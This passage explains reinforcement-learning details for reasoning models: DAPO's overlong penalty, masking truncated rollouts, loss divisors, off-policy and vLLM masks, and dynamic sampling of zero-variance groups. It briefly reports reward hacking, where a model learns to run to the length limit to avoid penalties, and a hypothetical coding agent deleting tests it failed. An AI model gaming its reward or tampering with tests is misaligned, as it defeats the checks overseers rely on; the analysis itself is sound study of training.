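Scaling the reward before applying the penalty reproduces DAPO's values. If the penalty came first, a wrong response in the buffer would drop from 0 to −0.5, and the scaling step would raise it back to 0 before mapping it to −1. Wrong and truncated responses would therefore escape the penalty. The penalty on correct responses would be twice as large, because the mapping doubles every difference, and a correct response that used the whole limit would score no better than a wrong one.

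The shaped rewards from a run with these settings show whether the penalty was applied before or after scaling. Any value below −1 means it was applied after, since scaling cannot produce such a value.

### Different penalties called DAPO

The name DAPO in a paper does not guarantee this formula. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, train models to list several interpretations of an unclear question, each with its answer. They name DAPO as their algorithm, but in the version they describe, the penalty multiplies the score:

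$$R^{\text{shaped}}=R\cdot\max\left(1-\alpha\cdot\frac{\max(n-L_{\max},\,0)}{L_{\max}},\ \beta_{\min}\right)$$

R is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, α sets how steeply the reward falls, and β_min is a floor that keeps a correct response from losing all its reward. L_max is the desired length, so it corresponds to DAPO's 16,384 tokens, not its 20,480. With L_max at 16,384 and α at 4, a correct response of 18,432 tokens is 12.5% too long and gets a reward of 1 − 4 × 0.125 = 0.5, provided β_min is lower than 0.5.

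A wrong response gets 0 at any length because the penalty multiplies a reward that is already 0. In the earlier group with one correct answer and six truncated responses, all fifteen failures would have an advantage of −0.26, so training would not reinforce the wrong answers that finished or favour short failures over long ones. Normalisation affects correct answers as before. If all 16 responses are correct and only one exceeds the desired length, that response has an advantage of −3.87 whatever the value of α.

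*Learning from Hard Prompts* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the original version, with scores of +1 and −1 and an added penalty. Yu and colleagues introduced the penalty to reduce noise in the reward, whereas Gan and colleagues present it as a way to save time spent generating very long responses during training.

Their paper also overlooks the penalty in a proof about DAPO's group filter. They reason that if all responses in a group are correct, all rewards are identical and every advantage is zero. This is true of the verifier scores but not of the shaped reward that the paper defines, because a single correct response in the buffer makes the rewards differ. The result still holds, since it concerns expected advantages and the advantages in a group always average zero. However, in a group of sixteen, the individual advantages could be −3.87 for the long response and +0.26 for each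 of the others.

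## Masking truncated rollouts out of the loss

A training run can also leave truncated responses out of the update, so that it neither rewards nor punishes them directly. In *DAPO*, Yu and colleagues call this *overlong filtering*, and they tried it before they introduced the soft penalty. It works as follows:

1. The software stops a rollout at the length limit and flags it as truncated.
2. The verifier scores the rollout, usually as a failure because it has no final answer.
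3. The trainer compares the scores within the group and computes the advantages.
4. The trainer puts a zero in the mask for every token of the truncated rollout.
5. When the trainer adds up the loss, those tokens contribute nothing, whatever their advantage.

The mask covers the whole response, including any sound reasoning thousands of tokens before the limit.

Yu and colleagues say only that they mask the loss of truncated samples. They don't specify whether a truncated rollout's score still counts towards the group's mean, or whether its tokens still count in the total that the trainer divides the loss by. Two runs that both mask truncated responses can therefore train on quite different signals.

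### Before or after the group comparison

In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI test two ways of handling a truncated rollout's score, *Adv-Mask-After* and *Adv-Mask-Before*. Both set the advantages of truncated rollouts to zero. With Adv-Mask-After, the trainer computes the mean and standard deviation from all the rollouts in the group. With Adv-Mask-Before, it computes them from the finished rollouts alone.

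Take a group of three finished correct answers and one truncated response, with scores of +1, +1, +1 and −1. Without a mask, each correct answer has an advantage of +0.58 and the truncated response has −1.73. Masking after the comparison removes the −1.73 and keeps the three values of +0.58. Masking before it leaves a group of three identical scores, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model. (Hugging Face's trainer uses the standard deviation that divides by G − 1, which gives +0.5 and −1.5 instead of +0.58 and −1.73.)

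The advantages in a group normally sum to zero. In this example, masking the truncated response leaves advantages that sum to +1.73. In general, if c of the G rollouts are correct and t are truncated, the remaining advantages sum to t√(c/(G−c)), assuming there is no length penalty. For 16 rollouts with eight correct, four wrong and four truncated, the sum is +4.

As of April 2026, Hugging Face's trainer masks truncated responses out of the loss but still includes them in the group's mean and standard deviation, so a truncated response lowers the baseline for the others. This is easy to miss in the source code, which zeroes the mask before scoring anything but ignores it when calculating those statistics. NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* describes the same choice, where truncated samples stay in the batch for the baseline but contribute nothing to the gradient. NeMo RL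 also leaves the mask off by default.

The order matters even more when a run combines the mask with the soft overlong punishment. In the earlier group of 16 with one correct answer, nine finished wrong answers and six truncated responses, the truncated ones had shaped rewards of −2. The resulting advantages depend on the mask:

| Rollout | No mask | Masked after | Masked before |
|---|---|---|---|
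| The correct one | +3.00 | +3.00 | +3.00 |
| Each finished wrong one | +0.33 | +0.33 | −0.33 |
| Each truncated one | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Masking the six truncated responses after the comparison still lets training reinforce the nine wrong answers, because the truncated responses lower the mean even though their own tokens no longer count toward the loss. Masking them before the comparison makes the advantages of the nine wrong answers negative.

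This combination is not unusual. Swift's *DAPO* page recommends both settings together, although it doesn't specify whether truncated responses stay in the group's mean.

### What each order trains the model to do

He and colleagues split the average training score into two factors, which helps show what the masks do. For a single problem, let q be the probability that a response finishes within the limit, and a the probability that a finished response is correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the average score is qa. Training can raise it by making the model finish more often or making its finished responses more accurate.

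Write ∇ for the gradient, the change in the model's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. The gradient of the average score has one part for each factor:

$$\nabla(qa)=a\,\nabla q+q\,\nabla a$$

GRPO also subtracts a baseline b, the group's mean, from every score. As long as all rollouts stay in the loss, this doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all possible responses have to add up to one and no update can raise them all together. If the truncated rollouts are missing, the subtraction no longer cancels out. The average update becomes

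$$a\,\nabla q+q\,\nabla a-b\,\nabla q$$

When the trainer masks after the comparison, b is the average score of all rollouts, qa. When it masks before, b is the average score of the finished ones, a. Substituting these values gives the following pressures:

| Treatment of truncated rollouts | Towards finishing | Towards accuracy when finished |
|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures, no mask | a∇q | q∇a |
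| Masked after the comparison | (1−q)a∇q | q∇a |
| Masked before the comparison | 0 | q∇a |

(The calculation assumes a large group, equal weight for every token and an update made before the model has changed. It also leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which rescales both pressures together.)

Masking after the comparison therefore keeps some of the pressure to finish. The truncated responses contribute nothing themselves, but an update that makes finished responses more probable overall has to make unfinished ones less probable. The share of the pressure that remains equals the truncation rate. He and colleagues report that, early in one of their runs, about 40 percent of responses hit the limit, so about 40 percent of the pressure would remain. With a truncation rate of 5 percent, only 5 percent would remain.

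Masking truncated rollouts before comparing rewards trains the model to be correct when it finishes, but puts no pressure on it to finish more often.

### The case for and against the mask

Yu and colleagues argue for the mask on the grounds that the default score can punish sound reasoning for its length. The motive was related for He and colleagues, who wanted training to improve accuracy within the limit instead of merely shortening responses to avoid a score of zero.

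The benefit shows in the earlier example of a careful method, which is more accurate but often truncated, and a quick one that always finishes. If the model uses each method half the time, the average advantages in a large group are:

| Treatment | Careful method | Quick method |
|---|---|---|
| No length limit | +0.35 | −0.35 |
| Truncated rollouts scored as failures | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| Masked after the comparison | +0.40 | +0.06 |
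| Masked before the comparison | +0.25 | −0.25 |

With either mask, training favours the careful method again, as it would without a limit. When the mask is applied after the comparison, both methods have positive average advantages because the negative advantages of the truncated attempts are missing. Since the model can't use both methods more often, training favours the one with the higher average.

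Whether this helps depends, again, on the purpose of the limit. If users will run the model under the same limit, masking trains the model to favor the method that gives them fewer correct answers.

The main argument against the mask is that it removes any direct penalty for never finishing. When truncated responses count as failures, a wrong answer scores no worse than an unfinished one, so finishing never lowers the reward, even if the answer is likely to be wrong. With the mask, a wrong answer can have a negative advantage, while an unfinished response always has an advantage of zero. Finishing is then better only if the chance of being right exceeds the baseline.

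Suppose 40 percent of a group's responses are truncated and 60 percent of the finished ones are correct. The baseline is 0.36 if the trainer masks truncated responses after the comparison and 0.60 if it masks them before. If a response has reached a point where its likely answer has an even chance of being right, finishing has a positive expected advantage with the first baseline and a negative one with the second. With the second baseline, running on to the limit would be safer because the response would be masked, and training can push the model to do this without the model reasoning about it.

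He and colleagues saw truncation rise when they masked before the comparison. They describe this as a form of reward hacking, in which the model improves the quantity it is trained on without getting better at the task. The calculation also fits their observation that masking after the comparison gave results between those of the other two treatments. They left both masks out of their final method.

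Some developers penalize truncation instead of masking it. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of ProRLv2 in NeMo RL* describes a "stop properly" penalty, which multiplies the reward of a truncated response by a coefficient between 0 and 1. The example configuration sets the coefficient to 0, so a truncated response gets a reward of 0 even if it contains a correct answer. This works as intended when rewards run from 0 to 1. On the ±1 scale, multiplying a score of −1 by 0 would raise it to 0, so an unfinished response would score higher than a finished wrong one. In the current NeMo RL code, setting the coefficient also switches off DAPO's length penalty.

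### What the trainer divides the loss by

A mask can also change how much the finished rollouts count toward the loss. Suppose the three correct answers in the group of four have 1,000 tokens each, and the fourth response is cut off at a limit of 5,000. Masking leaves 3,000 of the group's 8,000 tokens. Hugging Face's trainer has several ways of averaging the loss, which treat the 5,000 masked tokens differently in the April 2026 code. The table assumes that these four rollouts make up the whole batch and that one device processes them together.

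| `loss_type` | What the trainer divides by | Weight of a finished token, mask off | Weight of a finished token, mask on |
|---|---|---|---|
| `dapo` | All generated tokens (8,000) | 1/8,000 | 1/8,000 |
| `bnpo` | Tokens with a one in the mask | 1/8,000 | 1/3,000 |
| `grpo` | The rollout's own length, then the number of rollouts (4) | 1/4,000 | 1/4,000 |
| `dr_grpo` | The number of rollouts times the length limit (20,000) | 1/20,000 | 1/20,000 |

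The `dapo` and `bnpo` losses are identical until the developer turns on the mask. Each finished rollout then weighs about 2.7 times as much with `bnpo` as with `dapo`. For a finished rollout with an advantage of +0.58, the training signal is +0.19 with `bnpo` and +0.07 with `dapo`.

With `grpo`, the masked rollout contributes zero but still counts as one of the four, so each finished rollout keeps a quarter of the weight. `dr_grpo` also still counts the masked rollout, because its divisor depends only on the number of rollouts and the length limit, which masking doesn't change.

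Hugging Face's documentation for the `dapo` loss is misleading here. It describes the divisor as the number of active tokens in the accumulated batch, which would be 3,000 in the example. But the April code counts tokens right after generation, before it applies the truncation mask, so it gets 8,000. Later versions may behave differently, so anyone reconstructing a run needs to know which version it used. Swift's page lists `bnpo/dapo` as the value for token-level averaging, which implies that the two are interchangeable. If ms-swift's divisors match Hugging Face's, they stop being interchangeable when the overlong filter is turned on, as the page advises.

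The weights with `bnpo` also depend on the hardware setup, because the trainer counts active tokens separately in each local batch. If each device processes one rollout at a time, every finished rollout in the example has a weight of 1/4 instead of 1/3, and the result is the same as with `grpo`.

PyTorch's documentation of a similar loss offers a masked average over all tokens, which means dividing by 3,000. NVIDIA's GRPO guide gives the masked loss only as a sum over samples, so its formula doesn't show what the loss is divided by.

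The practical effect is smaller than a factor of 2.7 suggests, because Yu and colleagues train with AdamW. This optimiser rescales each parameter's update according to the recent size of its gradients, which largely cancels any factor that stays the same throughout training. It can't cancel variation from batch to batch. If half the tokens in a batch belong to truncated rollouts, the finished rollouts get half the total weight with `dapo`, but all of it with `bnpo`. With `bnpo`, a few short finished responses therefore have a large influence on the update whenever most of the batch runs over the limit.

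In either case, removing the truncated rollout affects this group more than the choice of divisor does. Without the mask, its 5,000 tokens would have a total signal of −1.08 with `dapo`, about five times the magnitude of the three correct answers' combined +0.22.

### Terms in the loss other than the reward

Many versions of GRPO add a term to the loss that doesn't depend on the rollout's score. The most common is a penalty for drifting away from the model's starting point, usually called the *KL penalty* after Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. DAPO leaves this penalty out.

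In Hugging Face's trainer, the truncation mask also removes the KL penalty, because the code adds the penalty to each token's loss before multiplying by the mask. No penalty then keeps the model near its starting point on those tokens. This has no effect with the default settings, which leave out the KL penalty.

Setting a truncated response's advantage to zero, as He and colleagues' definitions do, removes the reward's contribution but leaves every other term in place, so it isn't equivalent to masking the response out of the loss. Their loss has no KL penalty, but it includes an entropy bonus, which encourages varied token choices and switches on when the model's entropy falls below a target. They also divide the loss by the total number of tokens in the batch. If they used the same formula in the masking experiments, truncated responses still counted towards that total, and the entropy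 bonus could still encourage more variety in their tokens.

### Other masks that remove a whole rollout

Agents that write software or use tools can run out of time or steps as well as tokens. *DeepSWE Preview* describes *compact filtering*, which masks an agent's attempt if it reaches the maximum context length, spends more than 20 minutes on generation or reaches the maximum number of steps. Agentica and Together AI trained the agent from the Qwen3-32B model, according to Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025).

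An agent that reaches the step limit may be repeating the same failed command. One that reaches the time limit may only have had a slow server, so the same sequence of actions could count toward the loss one day and be masked another. The mask also excludes attempts that had already fixed the bug when they ran out of steps, whereas FrogNano's scoring rule gives them half credit.

NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)* describes the training of another coding agent with overlong filtering on, limits of 196,608 tokens and 200 turns, and a timeout of 3,600 seconds. NVIDIA's GRPO guide defines the filter as applying only to responses that reach the token limit. Under that definition, an attempt that ran out of turns or time would stay in the loss, and its reward would be its unfinished code's score on the tests. The configuration alone doesn't show whether this happens.

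Other masks remove rollouts that no longer represent the model in training, whether or not they hit a limit. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report on the model, introduces *off-policy sequence masking*. When a trainer spreads one batch of rollouts over several gradient steps, as DAPO does, the model drifts from the version that wrote them. The mask drops a rollout if its advantage is negative and the divergence between the two versions exceeds a threshold. The rationale is that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while mistakes it would now be unlikely to make can mislead it or destabilise training.

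Hugging Face's implementation subtracts the logarithm of each token's current probability from the logarithm of its probability at sampling, then averages the differences over the response. At the documentation's example threshold of 0.5, the mask applies once the tokens' current probabilities fall, on geometric average, below about 61 percent of their original values. The code repeats this test at every gradient step, so a rollout can contribute to the loss in one step and be masked in the next. The setting is off by default.

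The mask affects only negative advantages, so it leaves the rest of the group unbalanced, just as masking truncated responses after the comparison does.

The same trainer has another mask, which is on by default with vLLM, a program that speeds up text generation. vLLM and the training software compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, even with identical model parameters. The trainer divides the whole response's probability under the training software by its probability under vLLM and masks the response if the ratio exceeds 3. Otherwise, it multiplies the response's loss by the ratio, so a ratio below 1 reduces the response's weight without masking it.

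This rule is much stricter for long responses, because the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. In a response of 1,000 tokens, the product exceeds 3 if the average token is 0.11 percent more probable under the training software. At 10,000 tokens, 0.011 percent is enough. This check may therefore still drop some of the longest responses when truncation masking is turned off.

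NVIDIA's ProRLv2 guide describes a version that avoids this dependence on length. It uses the geometric mean of the token ratios and discards a response if the mean is below 0.999 or above 1.002. The upper bound is looser than Hugging Face's for responses longer than about 550 tokens and stricter for shorter ones. The guide also describes a mask called *icepop*, which removes individual tokens and keeps the rest of the response.

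### Why the reason for a mask matters

A loss weight of zero can have any of these causes, and its meaning depends on which one applies. Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether training discouraged a coding agent from deleting tests that its code failed, and finds 200 rollouts in which the agent did this. All 200 have a score of −1 and a final loss weight of zero.

Masked rollouts contribute the same zero to the loss whether they were masked for running out of time or for being off-policy. If the agent ran out of time in every rollout that showed a behaviour, training never directly discouraged that behaviour. If the rollouts were masked for being off-policy, training may already have discouraged it. Off-policy masking applies when a response with a negative advantage has become much less probable than it was at sampling, and earlier gradient steps on the same rollouts may have caused that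 drop. A mismatch between vLLM and the training software could also trigger the mask.

The reason also determines what else the rollout affected. In the April version of Hugging Face's trainer, the score of a masked rollout counts towards the group's mean whatever the reason for the mask, but the masks differ in other respects:

| Reason for the mask | Depends on the advantage | Can change between gradient steps | KL penalty still applies | Tokens still count in the `bnpo` divisor |
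|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | No | No | No | No |
| Off-policy masking | Yes, only if negative | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mismatch with vLLM | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A single field for the reason a rollout was masked may not be enough, because several reasons can apply to the same rollout. The code for the vLLM check multiplies the differences in probability by the mask before adding them up. For a truncated response that is already masked, the sum is zero and the ratio is 1, so the response passes. It passes the off-policy test in the same way. A record of these checks would then show no mismatch for the response, although the trainer never measured whether there was one.

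In NeMo RL, the mask for each sample is the product of two numbers. One is zero if the response was truncated, and the other is a loss multiplier from the dataset, which a developer can set to zero for an invalid example. From the product alone, a developer can't tell whether a masked sample was invalid or was a difficult problem that needed a longer response.

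## Dropping groups whose rollouts all score the same

The masks described so far remove individual rollouts from the loss. *Dynamic sampling*, another of DAPO's techniques, removes a prompt's whole group of rollouts when they all have the same score. Every advantage in such a *zero-variance group* is zero.

In *DAPO*, Yu and colleagues explain that as the model improves, it answers more prompts correctly in every attempt. Fewer groups in each batch then contribute to the update, and the gradient becomes smaller and noisier. Dynamic sampling replaces groups whose rollouts all score the same, so that every update uses the same number of informative groups.

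### How the trainer fills a batch

The sample settings in nano-verl's recipe ask for 1,536 prompts per round of generation and 512 per update. With DAPO's 16 responses per prompt, the procedure is as follows:

1. The model writes 16 responses to each of 1,536 prompts.
2. The trainer scores the responses and collects a metric, such as accuracy, for each one.
3. It drops every group in which the metric has a standard deviation of zero.
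4. If it has fewer than 512 groups, it stores them and goes back to the first step with new prompts.
5. Once it has at least 512, it keeps the first 512 and discards the rest.
6. It computes the advantages and updates the model.

The model stays the same between rounds, so all 512 groups come from one version of it.

Suppose 30 percent of groups pass the filter. The first round leaves about 461 groups, fewer than the 512 the trainer uses, so it runs a second, which brings the total to about 922. The trainer discards the extra 410. It has generated 49,152 responses and trains on 8,192 of them.

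verl's DAPO trainer discards the 410 surplus groups, though they would have been as useful as the ones it kept. Their prompts come up again only in the next pass through the data. The trainer cuts the batch by position, which follows prompt order, so the cut doesn't favour any kind of response. A system that filled its batch with whichever groups finished first would favour short responses.

The recipe also sets a maximum of ten rounds. If the batch still isn't full by then, the trainer stops with an error. NVIDIA's guide describes the same behaviour in NeMo RL.

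### How often a group survives

If the model solves a prompt with probability p and its G attempts are independent, all of them are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1−p)^G. The group survives a filter on accuracy with probability

$$P(\text{survive})=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

| Chance of solving the prompt | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
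| 5% or 95% | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Very easy and very hard prompts therefore still reach the update occasionally. With 16 rollouts, a prompt that the model solves 1 percent of the time is kept about once in seven tries, so each kept group requires generating about 108 responses on average.

Groups whose rollouts all score the same can make up most of a batch. In *Act Only When It Pays*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and found that late in training, only about 20 percent of prompts had responses with different rewards. At that rate, dynamic sampling has to generate about five times as many rollouts as it keeps to fill a batch.

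Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found in *No Prompt Left Behind* that zero-variance prompts made up roughly 30 to 99 percent of each batch across two training setups. In the harder setup, Qwen3-8B-Base initially solved about 2 percent of the problems in a batch. Dynamic sampling used 827,392 rollouts for 32 gradient steps, while plain GRPO used 540,672 rollouts for 1,056 steps. If 2 percent of groups passed the filter under nano-verl's sample settings, filling a batch would take 17 rounds, but the run would stop with an error after ten.

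Yu and colleagues argue that the extra rollouts need not slow training, because a synchronised system already spends most of its generation time waiting for the few longest responses. This makes sense for extra prompts in the same round, provided the hardware has room. But if the system runs a second round, it must also wait for the longest responses in that round.

### Whether dropping these groups changes the update

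Dropping the group might make no difference, because multiplying a token's contribution by an advantage of zero removes it. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) gives a condition under which this is true. With scores of +1 and −1 and no KL penalty, the gradient from one prompt is at most Mσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's scores and M limits how quickly the probability ratios can change with the model's parameters. When σ is zero, the gradient is also zero.

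The proof uses the fact that the absolute values of a group's advantages add up to Gσ. For 16 rollouts, the total is 16 if half the answers are correct, about 7.7 if only one is, and 0 if all the scores are the same.

Under this condition, removing zero-variance groups without replacing them changes the size of the gradient but not its direction. Suppose 384 of 512 groups have zero variance and all responses are equally long. Each of the remaining 128 groups then has four times its previous weight in the average, so the gradient is four times as large. As with the divisors discussed earlier, AdamW largely cancels this factor if it stays the same from batch to batch.

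Refilling the batch raises the number of informative groups in the update from 128 to 512. The random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of groups, so this cuts the relative noise by about half.

Removing groups whose rollouts all score the same magnifies the gradient's signal and the random differences between groups by the same factor, so removal alone doesn't improve the signal-to-noise ratio. *Selective Rollout* (2026) argues that it does, because these groups dilute the loss. Most of the reduction in noise under DAPO probably comes from refilling the batch.

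Refilling also changes the mix of prompts in the batch. Suppose the model solves half of the prompts 99 percent of the time and the other half 50 percent of the time. The easy prompts make up half of an unfiltered batch but only 13 percent of a filtered one. The expected direction of the update stays the same, because the easy prompts also supply only 13 percent of the groups whose scores differ in the unfiltered batch. But the trainer goes through the data faster, because it needs about 890 prompts to fill 512 places.

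Gan and colleagues argue that dynamic sampling distorts the update on hard prompts. If each response is correct with probability p, a correct response belongs to a zero-variance group only when the other G−1 responses are also correct, which happens with probability p^(G−1). Every advantage in such a group is zero, so dropping these groups divides the average advantage of correct responses by 1 − p^(G−1), the chance that at least one of the other responses is wrong. The average for wrong responses is likewise divided by 1 − (1−p)^(G−1), the chance that at least one of the others is correct.

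For a prompt that the model solves 10 percent of the time, with 16 rollouts, the average for correct responses is almost unchanged, while the average for wrong ones grows in size by a factor of 1.26. Gan and colleagues conclude that dynamic sampling trains the model mainly to avoid its wrong answers instead of building on the rare correct ones.

The calculation is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the filter also changes how many responses of each kind remain. In this example it removes about 21 percent of the wrong responses and almost none of the correct ones. The remaining wrong responses have 1.26 times the previous average advantage, so their total contribution is unchanged (0.79 × 1.26 ≈ 1). Within each surviving group, the positive and negative advantages still add up to zero.

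One proposed remedy is to double the advantage of correct responses in groups where fewer than half the answers are correct. Compared with DAPO, this raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 34.55 to 39.63 percent with Qwen3-4B-Base and from 41.49 to 46.89 percent with Qwen3-8B-Base. These gains are evidence for giving rare successes more weight, but they don't show that dynamic sampling had reduced that weight.

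Dropping a group changes the direction of the update if the loss contains a term that acts on tokens with zero advantage, such as a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. These terms normally apply to every prompt in the batch, including those the model always solves. When the trainer drops those groups, the terms no longer apply to their tokens. DAPO's objective has neither term, so it doesn't have this problem.

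A length penalty in the reward can give a group nonzero advantages even when its answers are all correct or all wrong. Whether the trainer drops such a group depends on the metric it uses to filter groups.

### Filtering on accuracy or on reward

The DAPO paper filters on accuracy. The recipe's example setting does the same with `metric: acc`, but verl also accepts other metrics:

| `metric` | What the trainer compares |
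|---|---|
| `acc` | Whether each answer is correct, or the verifier score if the scoring function returns a single number |
| `score` | The verifier score, before any length penalty |
| `seq_reward` | The verifier score plus the length penalty |
| `seq_final_reward` | The same sum, plus a KL penalty if the developer has added one to the reward |

Under the soft overlong punishment, a group of four wrong responses, one of them truncated, gets shaped rewards of −1, −1, −1 and −2. A filter on accuracy drops the group because all four responses are wrong. A filter on `seq_reward` keeps it because the rewards differ, and the advantages are +0.58 for each finished response and −1.73 for the truncated one. Training then reinforces three wrong answers because they were shorter than the truncated one.

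If all four responses in a group are correct, but one has 18,432 tokens and a shaped reward of +0.5, an accuracy filter again drops the group and a reward filter keeps it. The advantages are still −1.73 for the long response and +0.58 for each of the others, because normalisation cancels the size of the penalty.

| Group of four | Shaped rewards | Accuracy filter | Reward filter |
|---|---|---|---|
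| All wrong, one truncated | −1, −1, −1, −2 | Drops it | Keeps it |
| All correct, one with 18,432 tokens | +1, +1, +1, +0.5 | Drops it | Keeps it |
| All truncated without an answer | −2, −2, −2, −2 | Drops it | Drops it |
| Two correct, two wrong, all short | +1, +1, −1, −1 | Keeps it | Keeps it |

Groups whose responses differ only in length could take up much of a batch. If the model always solves a prompt but 5 percent of its responses reach the penalty buffer, about 56 percent of groups of 16 will contain at least one penalised response. A reward filter would keep nearly all of these groups, and the trainer would count them towards its 512 groups. Their share is likely to grow as accuracy rises.

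With an accuracy filter, the length penalty has no effect on prompts the model always solves, even though shortening responses is probably safest there. With a reward filter, the penalty does affect those prompts, but training can also reinforce short wrong answers on problems the model can't solve.

When the filter uses `seq_final_reward` and the reward includes a KL penalty, it drops very few groups. The KL penalty differs slightly for almost every response, so hardly any group has a standard deviation of exactly zero.

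In NVIDIA's guide, NeMo RL keeps groups whose rewards have a standard deviation above zero. The guide doesn't specify whether the trainer computes the standard deviation before or after the length penalty. Checking the batches from a particular run could settle this. If the trainer kept a group of four responses with identical verifier scores, and one of them was penalised for length, it must have computed the standard deviation after the penalty.

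Masking can also remove the training signal from a group that has passed the filter. The earlier group of three correct answers and one truncated response has mixed accuracy, so an accuracy filter keeps it. If the trainer then masks the truncated response before comparing scores within the group, only the three correct answers remain. Their scores are the same, so the group contributes nothing but still takes up one of the 512 places in the batch.

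### The average score of the surviving groups

The filter also affects the reward curve, which developers often use to follow a training run. With scores of 1 and 0, the average score in groups that survive an accuracy filter is

$$\frac{p-p^G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}$$

The numerator is the overall success rate minus the share of groups that are all correct, and the denominator is the probability that a group survives. Surviving groups of 16 average about 0.93 on a prompt that the model solves 99 percent of the time, and about 0.07 on one that it solves 1 percent of the time. Every surviving group averages between 1/16 and 15/16, so the curve can never reach 1, however good the model becomes.

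The curve can even fall while the model improves. Suppose the model solves half of the prompts 50 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent, then improves to 99 percent on the first half and stays at 10 percent on the second.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of all rollouts | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Average score of surviving groups | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The filtered average falls because filtering removes most groups for prompts the model has mastered and fills the batch with prompts that are still hard for it.

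verl's DAPO trainer computes its reward statistics after filtering, so its reward curve has this bias. NVIDIA's guide recommends monitoring a metric called `filtered_reward`, which is likewise the average over groups with varying rewards. A reward curve from a run with dynamic sampling is therefore not comparable with one from a run without it.

Filtering can also distort the measured truncation rate. If every response to a prompt hits the length limit without an answer, both kinds of filter drop the group. If this happens on a tenth of the prompts and no other response is truncated, the true truncation rate is 10 percent, but the rate in the filtered batch is zero.

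### Predicting which prompts will be useful

Several methods try to avoid generating zero-variance groups. GRESO, by Zheng and colleagues, does this using each prompt's history. In their GRPO run, more than 90 percent of the prompts with a zero-variance group in one pass through the data also had one in an earlier pass. About 20 percent of prompts with an earlier zero-variance group became useful again.

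GRESO therefore skips these prompts at random instead of excluding them for good. The probability of skipping a prompt is

$$1-p_e^{\,z}$$

Here z is the prompt's most recent count of consecutive zero-variance groups, and p_e is a base probability of trying the prompt anyway. If p_e were 0.5, the trainer would skip a prompt half the time after one zero-variance group and 87.5 percent of the time after three in a row.

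The 90 percent figure is weaker evidence of predictability than it looks. If a random 80 percent of groups had zero variance in each pass, a prompt would still have a 96 percent chance of at least one such group in two earlier passes. GRESO's time savings are more convincing. Compared with dynamic sampling, it made generation up to 2.4 times faster and training overall up to 2.0 times faster, with similar accuracy.

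Le and colleagues also tested GRESO and found smaller savings. For the same number of gradient steps, it needed about 36 percent fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 24 percent fewer with Qwen3-8B-Base.

Other methods estimate a prompt's difficulty directly. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) scores candidate prompts before generation and keeps those with an intermediate predicted chance of success. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) reports performance comparable to dynamic sampling with 31 to 34 percent of the rollouts. When rewards are continuous, it ranks prompts by predicted reward variance, which is useful because a filter that drops only groups with a reward standard deviation of exactly zero would remove very few.

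*CERO* (2026) uses predicted reward variation to decide which prompts should get rollouts. In a test on 32,000 groups of eight responses, it sorted the groups into seven bins by predicted variation. Across the bins, the predicted variation and the observed variance had a correlation of 0.97. However, each bin averages thousands of groups, which removes most of the chance variation, so the predictions for individual prompts are probably much less accurate.

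Skipping a prompt can change the direction of training because it loses any mixed groups the prompt would have produced, whereas dropping a zero-variance group after generation removes only zero advantages. If the model solves a prompt 1 percent of the time, about 15 percent of its groups of 16 rollouts will be mixed, and the rare correct answers in those groups have very large advantages. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) makes the broader point that the choice of prompts changes the training objective, even if the trainer computes advantages in the same way.

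*Selective Rollout* decides during generation whether to drop a group. It is designed for agents, whose rollouts took up about 95 percent of training time in its experiments. If a group seems likely to get identical rewards, the method stops all its rollouts early. This saves computation, but the stopped rollouts have no final scores that could be used to check the prediction.

*Prompt replay* (2026) instead stores prompts that recently gave a strong learning signal and mixes them with new ones. The model writes new responses to the stored prompts each time. The method greatly reduced the number of zero-variance prompts. Accuracy rose faster than the baseline's at first, but eventually levelled off at about the same value.

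A trainer can also try to make the responses to a prompt more varied. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, based on the prompt's history. If a higher temperature lowered the success rate on an easy prompt from 99 to 95 percent, the chance that a group of 16 responses would include both successes and failures would rise from 15 to 56 percent. Part of the new signal would then come from mistakes the model rarely makes at its usual temperature.

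### Training on zero-variance groups

Le and colleagues propose using these groups instead of dropping them. Their method, RL-ZVP, rewards the responses in an all-correct group and penalises those in an all-wrong group. It gives each token its own advantage:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t}=\begin{cases}\alpha H_{i,t}, & \text{if all responses are correct}\\[4pt] -\alpha\,(H_i^{\max}-H_{i,t}), & \text{if all responses are wrong}\end{cases}$$

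H_{i,t} is the entropy of the model's prediction at token t of response i, H_i^max is the highest entropy in that response, and α sets the overall strength. Groups with mixed scores keep their ordinary GRPO advantages.

Suppose α is 0.1 and the highest entropy in a response is 2.0. In an all-correct group, a token with that entropy has an advantage of +0.20, and a token with an entropy of 0.2 has an advantage of +0.02. In an all-wrong group, the same tokens have advantages of 0 and −0.18. Le and colleagues chose this weighting because high-entropy tokens often mark where a line of reasoning begins or branches. The method reinforces these tokens most in correct responses and penalises them least in wrong ones, so that the model can still explore other paths.

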